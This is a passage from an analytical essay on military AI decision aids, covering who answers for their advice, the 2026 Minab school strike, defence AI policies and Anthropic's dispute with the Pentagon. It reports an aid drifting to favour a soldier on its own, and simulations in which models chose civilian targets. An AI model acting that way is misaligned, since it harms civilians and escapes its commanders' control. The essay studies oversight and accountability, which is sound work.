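| Operator's profile | The profile is accurate, but it includes a tendency that the law forbids | The people who allowed that attribute |
| Triage protocol | The protocol is poor, or the code departs from it | The institution that issued it, or the developers and testers |
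| Commander's intent | The weights don't reflect what the commander wanted | The staff who set them, and the commander if he or she approved them |
| Rules of engagement | The aid used an old version | Whoever had to update it |
| Any of these | The facts were wrong | The people who keep the data, and anyone who skipped a check |

Suppose Medic 1 from the evacuation case delegates the decision to an aid that copies the medic's profile, with an affiliation target of 0.7 and no legal filter. The aid evacuates the soldier, and the prisoner dies. The medic didn't make this choice, though it looks like the medic's own. If the aid matches the medic in 80% of cases, the medic would have decided one case in five differently, and an investigator can't tell whether this was one of them. The medic may not know that the profile contains a number for loyalty.

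The medic is still responsible for delegating the decision, and for not stepping in if the prisoner obviously needed the seat more. But the people who put loyalty into the profile and approved it probably deserve more of the blame. Developers could reduce the problem by showing operators a dozen decisions that their profile would produce, including uncomfortable ones, and recording which they endorse. An operator would then find it harder to disown a later decision, but only if it resembled one they had endorsed.

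Aligning an aid to doctrine moves responsibility towards the people who wrote the rule, coded it and approved the result. If the aid tags a casualty grey because "likely to survive" is defined as a chance above 50%, someone chose that threshold. Published doctrine at least identifies who issued it. Developers are harder to hold accountable. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected contractors from design-defect claims if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor had warned the government of dangers it knew about.

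If a casualty dies after a medic overrides the protocol, the medic has to explain why they ignored it. Even a medic who followed the protocol may have to explain why they didn't use their own judgement. If superiors punish medics more readily for failed overrides than for deaths under the protocol, they teach medics to follow the aid.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a medic disagrees with the aid in 100 cases and is right in 60 of them. Suppose also that superiors discipline medics for half of all failed overrides but for only 5% of failures in which the medic followed the protocol.

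| What the medic does in all 100 cases | Right decisions | Wrong decisions | Disciplinary cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides the aid | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Follows the aid | 40 | 60 | 3 |

If an army reviews overrides more strictly than followed recommendations, a medic who wants to avoid trouble will follow the aid, and 20 more casualties will get the wrong decision. The army can avoid this by reviewing a sample of followed recommendations just as strictly.

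### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that for certain machines, nobody can fairly answer at all. Andreas Matthias set out the argument in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004):

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and can control it.
2. A machine that keeps learning in use changes its own rules, so neither its makers nor its users can fully predict or control it.
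3. Nobody is therefore responsible for some of what it does.

Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argues that an army can fight justly only if someone is responsible for the deaths it causes. For a truly autonomous weapon, he considers whether the programmers, the commander who sent it or the weapon itself could be responsible. He argues that blaming the programmers or the commander would be unfair because they don't control the weapon's choices, and that punishing a machine makes no sense because it can't suffer. Sparrow concludes that armies shouldn't use such weapons.

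An advisory aid doesn't fit Sparrow's argument well, because a person makes the final choice. An aid that has delegated authority and keeps refitting itself to its operator comes closer to satisfying Matthias's second premise. In the feedback model of drift, such an aid eventually began to favour the soldier, though nobody had decided it should.

One reply rejects Matthias's first premise. A person who lets a dangerous dog run loose is responsible for the bite even without having predicted whom it would bite, and an officer who fields an untested aid is in a similar position. Sparrow accepts that commanders take on such risks with ordinary weapons that sometimes miss, but thinks blaming them becomes less fair the more autonomous the weapon is. This objection is weaker for a triage aid, because an army can measure the aid's error rate beforehand. If tests show that it tags 10% of casualties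 wrongly, whoever approves it has accepted roughly that many errors and can fairly be asked to defend the figure. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller make a related argument in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), comparing the acceptable failure rate of a weapon to the tolerances engineers set for a bridge.

*Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens, 2015) proposes instead that a senior person accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. This gives victims someone to hold to account. But volunteering for punishment doesn't make a person guilty of an error they couldn't have prevented, so the proposal works better for duties to apologise, compensate and repair than for punishment.

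The Kabul strike killed civilians and nobody was punished, even though no autonomous weapon was involved. This suggests that AI isn't the only cause of accountability gaps, though it doesn't make them acceptable. Refusing to use decision aids can also put civilians at risk. The Dutch think tank HCSS's *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025) mainly warns about targeting aids, but accepts that they can sometimes protect civilians by helping to prevent violations.

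For most decision aids, the more serious problem is probably that many people each hold a small share of the responsibility. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) describe authority spreading across designers, commanders and operators as software becomes more autonomous, which makes it less clear who caused an outcome. Criminal law handles this poorly because each person's share may be too small to amount to a crime.

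### The moral crumple zone

When many people share responsibility, the person nearest the accident may get most of the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a moral crumple zone in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and Elish argues that a human operator can similarly absorb blame, protecting the technology and the people behind it.

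She starts from the fact that designers, managers and operators share control over an automated system. The operator often has the formal authority to intervene but too little time or information to use it well. Courts, journalists and the public tend to look for the last person who could have acted, so the operator tends to get more blame than their control justifies.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Its speed sensors iced over, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew stalled the aircraft. Accounts of the crash emphasised the pilots' errors, but automation had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude.

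An operator profile could make the crumple zone worse, because an army or a developer could argue that the aid only did what the medic would have done. That argument would be weak if the profile came from only a few probes.

Elish describes a tendency and relies on a few well-chosen cases, which don't show that operators are usually blamed unfairly. Some operators deserve blame, such as a medic who sees a casualty deteriorating and does nothing because the screen is still green. An investigator can distinguish fair blame from unfair by asking how long the operator had to respond, what the screen showed, and whether anyone in that post had ever successfully rejected a recommendation.

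### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, an American strike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported that two cruise missiles killed 157 people, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media put the death toll at 168 children and 14 adults, according to KEYT.

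The Pentagon still hadn't published its investigation by 23 October, and Bloomberg had reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections. Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, according to KEYT, and in May the command's head said the full investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026)). In July, Associated Press (2026) found that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released any findings, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the site had been struck.

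The main cause is clearer. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. Officers at Central Command had created the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The school building had once belonged to the neighbouring base. According to Just Security, the Revolutionary Guard's navy used other buildings on the same block, which were lawful targets.

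Central Command also used Maven and Claude to generate and rank targets during the campaign. Whether they affected this target is less certain, because the evidence comes from unnamed sources. Bloomberg's sources, who were involved in the internal review, said that Maven recommended the site as a target for the first day and that some staff trusted its recommendations too much. EconoTimes, which summarises their account, adds that civilian-harm specialists hadn't assessed the site. Bloomberg linked this partly to staff cuts. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people instead.

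Both accounts can be true, because people could have left an old military label on the school and Maven could then have passed that label on as a recommendation. None of the reports shows that Claude or any other language model chose the school, or that Maven ordered the strike. The reports also don't show whether officers would have hit the site without Maven's recommendation, which an investigator would need to know to decide how much the aid contributed.

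Two further reports suggest that people had chances to catch the error. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site years before the strike, but the note never reached the people choosing targets because military systems didn't exchange information. CNN's sources said that, for the sake of "expediency", officials had ignored repeated warnings in the Pentagon's target-development software to recheck old intelligence (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026)).

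If CNN's sources are right, identifiable people decided to skip a check, so Minab isn't a responsibility gap. An official quoted by KEYT instead described failures at several layers going back years. That would make it harder to find one culpable person and more tempting to blame whoever approved the coordinates. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but that doesn't settle how much of the blame belongs to the people who kept the records, set the pace or cut the staff.

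In September, human rights experts commissioned by the UN made the strongest legal finding so far, that there were "reasonable grounds" to believe the United States had committed war crimes in two strikes, one of them at Minab (Associated Press, *UN-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes*, 2026). A criminal conviction requires a higher standard of proof. An officer who sincerely believed that the building was military could argue that they never intended to attack a school, though that argument would be weaker if they had dismissed a warning. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues more broadly that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. That could make the state responsible even if no individual is guilty of a crime.

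At a hearing on 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). This appears to be the hearing announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), which lists five witnesses from rights groups, research institutes and a university. The list includes no Pentagon official or Palantir employee, so the hearing is better evidence of what critics fear than of what happened at Minab.

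Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, which can now reassess the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies. It still can't correct the military's authoritative databases, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). An aid aligned to a strict rule on rechecking old intelligence couldn't have corrected those databases either, but it could have kept the school off the list until someone reviewed it again.

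### Records for an inquiry

An investigator can't assign responsibility for an aid's advice without knowing whether anyone used the aid. In February 2024, American airstrikes in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally. A senior official said at the time that the strikes used AI targeting, but when The Independent and the monitoring group Airwars investigated, a military spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing" whether specific strikes had used AI.

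Every aid should therefore record the facts it used and how old they were, the options it showed and those it discarded, its recommendation, the operator's choice, and any reason for an override. The record also needs the time of each step and the name of anyone who dismissed a warning. Each alignment target adds some items of its own:

| Alignment target | Further items to record |
|---|---|
| Operator's profile | The profile and its version, the date of measurement, the attributes in use |
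| Triage protocol | The protocol and its version, every threshold, the rule for breaking ties |
| Commander's intent | The commander's own words, the weights, and who chose them |
| Rules of engagement | The rule set and its version, when it took effect, who issued it |

The aid has to save each recommendation, because a language model may give a different answer when an investigator runs it again. The army should also keep a working copy of each model, or require its supplier to do so. Otherwise a change of supplier, such as the Pentagon's move away from Claude, could leave nobody able to test how the old model behaved.

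Most of this takes none of the operator's time. Writing reasons does, but an aid could require them only when the operator overrides it. With 1,000 recommendations a day and a 10% override rate, reasons that take 30 seconds each would add up to 50 minutes of staff work. The other 900 recommendations would be approved without a written reason, and over-reliance is most likely to go unnoticed among those approvals. The time stamps would help detect it, since an approval three seconds after the recommendation appeared suggests that nobody checked it carefully.

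### A medic's moral profile as evidence

The profile is the most sensitive item in these records. A medic's scores for loyalty, merit and personal safety could interest a promotion board, a prosecutor, a prisoner's family or an enemy who captures the device. ITM's participants answered probes for research, but medics who used a fielded aid would leave their answers with an employer who can punish them.

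A high affiliation score is weak evidence that loyalty drove a particular decision. Suppose loyalty would sway 20% of medics in a case like the evacuation seat. Suppose also that 80% of those medics have a high affiliation score, but so do 30% of the others, because of measurement error or because they chose the "loyal" answers for clinical reasons. Out of 100 medics, 40 would then have high scores (16 + 24), and loyalty would sway only 16 of them. An investigator who inferred a loyalty motive from a high score would be wrong about the other 24.

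American courts martial generally don't allow character evidence to prove that a person acted in character on a particular occasion. Administrative boards apply looser rules of evidence, so the profile might do more damage there.

The profile could also count against the commander. In its 2001 Čelebići appeal judgment, the Yugoslavia tribunal said that learning, for example, that some soldiers have a violent or unstable character may be enough to put a commander on notice. A loyalty score is much less alarming. But if the records also showed that a medic repeatedly left prisoners until last when they needed care more urgently, a commander who had seen both the profile and the records would find it hard to claim ignorance.

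Using profiles for discipline would also make them less accurate. Medics who expected their answers to appear in a disciplinary file would give the answers that regulations favour. The aid would then follow those regulations while the army still described the aid's choices as the medic's own, and the medic could be held accountable for a profile that was partly false.

American military aviation has partly solved a similar problem. After a serious crash, safety investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality to encourage them to speak openly, and the services don't use those statements for discipline. A separate legal investigation gathers its own evidence. An army could treat profiles the same way, giving the scores only to safety investigators who need to reconstruct a recommendation. Legal investigators would still get the facts, the recommendation and the medic's stated reason.

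This protection shouldn't hide the army's choices. If an aid could weigh a casualty's unit, the prisoner's family has a strong claim to know that. The army can disclose which attributes it allowed without revealing any one medic's scores. The army also can't simply delete the profiles when medics leave, because international law generally sets no time limit on prosecuting war crimes. A sealed copy, opened only for a formal inquiry, would be safer, though someone could still steal it. Leaving affiliation and merit out of the profile, as the law on the wounded seems to require, would remove the most damaging scores.

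## What defence AI policies imply

An inquiry into a bad recommendation would compare what people did with what their institution's policy required. None of the main defence AI policies specifies whether designers should align a decision aid to the operator or to doctrine. Most cover who must exercise judgement, what testers should check and who is accountable for the result, and the wording on these points affects that choice.

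### Which American policies are in force

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the main American rule on weapons that act with some independence. It repeats five ethical principles that the Secretary of Defense adopted in February 2020, which require all of the department's AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway of 2022 broke the principles down into 64 tasks.

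Two newer texts put more weight on speed. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that calls for an "AI first" force. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, sets AI policy for the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies.

| Text | Apparent status in early December 2026 |
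|---|---|
| Ethical principles (2020) | In force |
| Pathway (2022) | In force, with 29 of its 64 tasks incomplete in April |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | In force, but the President has ordered an update |
| AI strategy (January 2026) | In force |
| NSPM-11 (June 2026) | In force, replacing an earlier memorandum, NSM-25 |

*Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026 by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), treats the principles and the Pathway as current guidance. The update to the directive was due by 3 September, but no revised version seems to be public, so the 2023 wording still matters, though it may not last. A week after Trump signed NSPM-11, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid update. He asked how the Pentagon would limit those risks if it shortened testing or made it harder for commanders and operators to exercise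 judgement.

Congress could also write its own rules. A Senate committee approved detailed provisions on autonomous weapons and military AI, while the House version leaves more to the Pentagon. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* described the legislation's path through Congress as uncertain.

The January strategy set up a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements on testing, contracting and hiring if they don't come from statute, as Kane and Chaudhry explain. The directive and the ethical principles are in force, but they are departmental policy, so the board could perhaps waive some of the testing they require. This is an inference from the board's powers, not a reported decision.

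### Judgement, testing and responsibility in eight texts

Britain's Ministry of Defence set out five principles in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022). JSP 936, a 2024 directive, turns them into duties for British defence organisations, which must appoint senior officers for responsible AI. NATO adopted six principles of responsible use in 2021. More than 50 states support the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, but it isn't legally binding.

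| Text | Who must exercise judgement | What testers should check | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical principles | Defence personnel | Safety, security and effectiveness within defined uses | Defence personnel |
| Pathway | No single role | Whether users can justifiably trust the system | The offices responsible for each task |
| Directive 3000.09 | Commanders and operators | Whether a weapon works as expected and within their intentions | People who authorise, direct or operate the weapon |
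| January 2026 strategy | No general rule | Effect on the mission | No general rule |
| NSPM-11 | No general rule | Reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability | Commanders and agency heads, for certain obligations |
| British policy | People with a defined means of control | Reliability, robustness and security | People with clearly established responsibility |
| NATO principles | People who develop and use AI | Safety, security and robustness within defined uses | People with clear responsibility |
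| Political Declaration | Trained personnel, in context | Safety, security and effectiveness within defined uses | A responsible human chain of command |

These entries paraphrase the texts. Any conclusion about alignment targets is an inference, because none of the texts uses that idea.

NSPM-11 comes closest to addressing the question. It requires AI systems to be steerable, which it defines as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour "to pursue a given set of objectives". Software that can follow either a medic's profile or SALT fits that definition, and the memorandum doesn't specify who gives the objectives. Elsewhere it leans towards the institution by calling for AI that respects the chain of command. That chain doesn't set a medic's affiliation value, although a commander could authorise aids that use it. NSPM-11 is most naturally read as allowing alignment to the operator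 if the institution has chosen it.

### Commanders and operators in Directive 3000.09

The directive's best-known rule is that designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This rule is about who makes the judgment, so it doesn't favour aligning an aid's advice to the operator over aligning it to doctrine. An aid that shows soldiers the rules of engagement and leaves the decision to them satisfies the requirement at least as well as one that imitates the soldiers.

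It is harder to say whether a soldier has exercised judgement when the soldier delegates a decision to software that copies their profile. ITM's supporters could reply that the soldier did so in advance, by answering the probes and choosing to delegate. The directive doesn't rule this out. It allows some weapons to select and attack targets after a person has activated them, so judgement can come before the engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the 2012 version of the policy never required a "human in the loop".

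The reply is still weak, because someone who answers probes in a classroom knows nothing about the later case, whereas a commander who activates a defensive weapon at least knows where the weapon is and what is approaching.

The word "appropriate" has no formal or agreed definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. American diplomats explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, since the right level of judgement depends on the weapon and the situation. British policy has a similar phrase, "context-appropriate human involvement". The flexibility is reasonable for a rule that has to cover both missile defence and a patrol's drone, but it gives software designers little guidance.

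Testing under the directive must give confidence that a weapon completes its engagements in a way "consistent with commander and operator intentions". The phrase treats the two as one set of intentions, and the directive has no explicit rule for conflicts between them. At the river crossing, for example, the captain might want an armed drone to stay over the bridge while its operator wants to chase a truck. If the weapon can't stay within its limits, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. But the operator already has a duty to follow the rules of engagement and the captain's orders, so the captain's intentions probably take priority under the directive where the two differ.

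### When a decision aid counts as a weapon

The directive covers only weapon systems, so its rules on human judgement and testing don't apply to a triage aid or to software that only plans supply routes. The ethical principles still apply to the triage aid, and medical device law may too.

Targeting aids are harder to classify. The directive's glossary lists cueing and prioritising targets as functions of a semi-autonomous weapon system, so the directive seems to cover software that ranks targets as part of such a weapon, but Maven is separate from the missiles and aircraft it recommends. Just Security finds it unclear how to classify AI that proposes courses of action to commanders. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right.

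Reclassifying targeting aids as weapons would have a limited effect. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding, but semi-autonomous ones don't. If a person still selects each target, a reclassified Maven would probably count as semi-autonomous and would not need those approvals. It would still have to pass realistic tests, give operators clear feedback, and use data sources that relevant personnel can audit. Those requirements are directly relevant to the problem of old intelligence, but not to the question of whose values should determine how targets are ranked.

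Operator profiles would cause a further problem in an autonomous weapon. A modified weapon needs a new senior review if changes to its algorithms take it outside what officials previously approved. Officials could hardly review a separate version for every operator, so they would have to approve a range, such as any risk aversion between 0.3 and 0.7, and testers would have to check the whole range. The directive does not explicitly provide for profiles or ranges.

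International rules may leave the same gap. Governments meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to begin developing rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of talks, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draft the rules, and governments haven't decided whether they will be binding. Disagreement over definitions has helped slow the talks. If the rules cover only weapons that select and attack targets without further human action, they might apply to a targeting aid with delegated authority to fire, but they won't apply to an advisory aid, even one whose operator has nine seconds to disagree.

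### Testing requirements favour a shared standard

Under the American principles, AI must have "explicit, well-defined uses", and testers must check it within those uses for as long as it is in service. NATO and the Political Declaration have almost the same requirement. This requirement suits an aid aligned to a protocol, because the institution can define the use as "assign SALT categories to adult casualties", prepare a set of cases with agreed answers, and run the same test after every update.

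The requirement doesn't rule out an aid aligned to the operator, but it makes testing more time-consuming. Suppose an army has 2,000 medics and wants to check each profile against 40 new decisions. At a minute per decision, the medics would need about 1,330 hours to supply the reference answers, on top of the time they spent answering the original probes. The army could test a sample of 100 medics instead. If five of their profiles failed, about 100 medics across the force would probably have a bad profile, and the army wouldn't know which ones.

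ITM's supporters can argue that "match this medic's choices at least 80% of the time" is itself a well-defined use, and the text seems to support that reading. An aid that met this target would be reliable in the sense that it does what its designers intended. The reliability principle doesn't cover whether copying the medic is a good idea.

The Political Declaration asks states to make sure that critical safety features haven't degraded in military AI that keeps learning or updating itself. This provision clearly covers an aid that refits itself to its operator every week, but mostly doesn't cover one that applies a fixed protocol. NSPM-11 adds that no company may be able to materially modify a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. If a supplier ran the weekly refitting, the government would need to approve it, at least as a process. An army that did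 its own refitting wouldn't face this restriction but would still have to test the results.

The January strategy, by contrast, requires the Pentagon to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of release, according to Kane and Chaudhry, who warn that shortening evaluation will leave a model's failures unidentified. Switching models affects every kind of aid, because two models can respond differently to the same protocol or profile. Checking one protocol in 30 days is feasible if the test cases already exist, but checking thousands of profiles in that time would require stored answers from every operator, as well as staff to investigate the mismatches.

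The provisions on bias restrict operator alignment less than they first appear to. The American principle calls for "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias", and NATO's wording is similar. Read literally, neither covers a high affiliation target, because whoever sets one introduces the bias on purpose. The British principle is somewhat wider because it also covers unintended harms, so it could apply if loyal advice led to the deaths of prisoners whom nobody meant to neglect. Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention is a firmer reason to leave affiliation out of a triage aid.

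Traceability favours doctrine only slightly. It requires relevant personnel to understand an AI system well enough, with the help of auditable methods and data. A published protocol meets that standard more easily than a private psychological profile, but a profile of six labelled numbers is easier to audit than the baseline model's unstated preferences.

### Trust and understanding favour the operator

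The Pathway gives the best support for aligning decision aids to the operator. One of its six priorities is the trust of the people who use AI in war, and it presents responsible AI as a way to overcome hesitancy and so speed up adoption. ITM has a similar aim.

The Pathway expects trust to come from training, testing, monitoring and user feedback, whereas ITM's experiments look at trust that comes from similarity. A designer who cites the Pathway in favour of operator profiles would have to show that the profiles make the aid more trustworthy, not just more trusted. The Political Declaration also counts against relying on agreement alone. It asks states to train personnel to make judgements suited to the context and to resist automation bias, and an operator who sees their own opinions on the screen may have less reason to check them.

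British policy requires that the relevant individuals understand AI systems and their outputs. An aid that reasons as the medic does might be easier for the medic to understand, but a medic trained in SALT might understand an aid that follows SALT just as easily. The British principle of human-centricity also requires assessing an AI system's effects on people, including casualties and civilians as well as the medic.

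The policies don't specify what an aid should do when an experienced operator disagrees with a protocol, how large the difference between two casualties should be before the operator's preferences stop counting, or who may see a medic's profile. They give designers reasons to test and document the choice of an alignment target, but designers still need someone with authority to make that choice.

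### Who answers under the policies

The American principle on responsibility covers the development, deployment and use of AI, so the people who built or approved an aid can't leave all the responsibility to its operator. But the principle doesn't set out how to divide responsibility between them. Directive 3000.09 adds a duty of care for people who authorise, direct or operate weapons, which applies alongside the older law of command responsibility.

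NSPM-11 makes commanders and agency heads accountable "at every level of command", but only for obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties. The passage isn't a general rule about battlefield decisions, so it doesn't specify who should be held accountable if an aid gives the last evacuation seat to the wrong casualty.

The British approach is more useful to an investigator because JSP 936 requires senior officers with specific duties for responsible AI. Such an officer might prefer a protocol they can read to thousands of profiles they can't, but this is a guess about incentives, and the directive contains no preference between the two.

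### Three people in ten posts

A policy also needs people to apply it. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports GAO's finding that only three of the ten responsible AI posts that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office was authorised to fill were filled in February 2026. The office didn't expect to fill the rest while it was restructuring. By then the department had reported 378 uses of AI, or 126 for each filled post. That ratio overstates the staffing shortage, because the armed services and agencies do most of the work of applying the principles.

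The Pentagon council that should help with coordination didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that they had problems during that period that collaboration would have eased, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The council has resumed meeting but still had no charter when GAO reported. GAO recommended writing one and dealing with the staffing needs, and the Pentagon agreed to both.

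GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), four said that no requirements for their project matched the department's responsible AI priorities, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor their project's outputs. The Air Force complained that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency, which makes the traceability principle hard to meet whatever the alignment target. These answers show that some projects go ahead without the requirements that the policies assume, though ten projects can't represent all 378.

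The staffing figures may have changed since February. In November, the Pentagon renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office and described its mission as unchanged, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). The shortage gives designers a practical reason to choose simple alignment targets, because three people could review a handful of protocols but not individual profiles for a whole force.

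### The supplier's claim on the model

The company that develops a language model also influences how an aid behaves. Its training shapes the model's default behaviour, including the refusals that researchers have measured on military questions. Its usage policy sets contract terms on what customers may do with the model. An army adds any protocol or operator's profile on top of both.

The January strategy is meant to remove the contractual limits. According to GAO, it calls for models without usage policies that could limit lawful military applications. Hegseth also directed the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave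 the company three days to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic refused. In March, Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts these events from the later court opinion.

The Pentagon argues that it can't depend on a supplier that may limit lawful operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael pointed to Anthropic's ability to change the model's weights and safeguards. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which he said raised concern that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding and said that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". It argued that the Pentagon had punished it for protected speech and had skipped the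 legally required notice.

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but held that the statute doesn't require a bad motive. In response to the point about the kill switch, it noted that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department can't keep using old ones. Judge Henderson dissented because she read the statute as aimed at deliberate subversion and thought it didn't cover a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes.

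In August, a court in California set aside a separate designation made under a narrower law. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). In November, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree, based on three earlier cases in which it reversed rulings for the executive.

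The majority's point about training also applies to other suppliers. A company that accepts every lawful use still decides how its model weighs competing values, and the customer may not notice. On 1 May, after the dispute began, the Pentagon raised the number of companies whose models it allows on its most highly classified networks from one to eight. That reduces its dependence on any one company, but it also means the same protocol may run on models that behave differently. The January strategy makes a model's "objectivity" a main criterion for buying it. That criterion makes sense when a model identifies a tank, but it isn't clear what an objective recommendation would be for a difficult decision in DARPA's sense.

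Anthropic's two restrictions would have little effect on most aids that armies now use. Neither concerns triage, and a person who selects targets from a ranked list isn't obviously engaged in autonomous warfare. The restriction on autonomous warfare would matter if an operator delegated the decision to fire to the aid. Drinkall's simulations, in which models sometimes chose civilian targets, give some reason for caution about doing so. The Pentagon could accept that evidence and still argue that its own directive, rather than a supplier's contract, should set the limit.

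Under an "any lawful use" policy, the army would also have to load its rules of engagement into the model, because they are often stricter than the law. At the invented checkpoint, soldiers needed the company commander's approval to shoot at the tyres of a fleeing car. If the law allowed the shot without that approval, a model that helps with anything lawful would help a soldier who hadn't got approval, unless someone had loaded the commander's rule.
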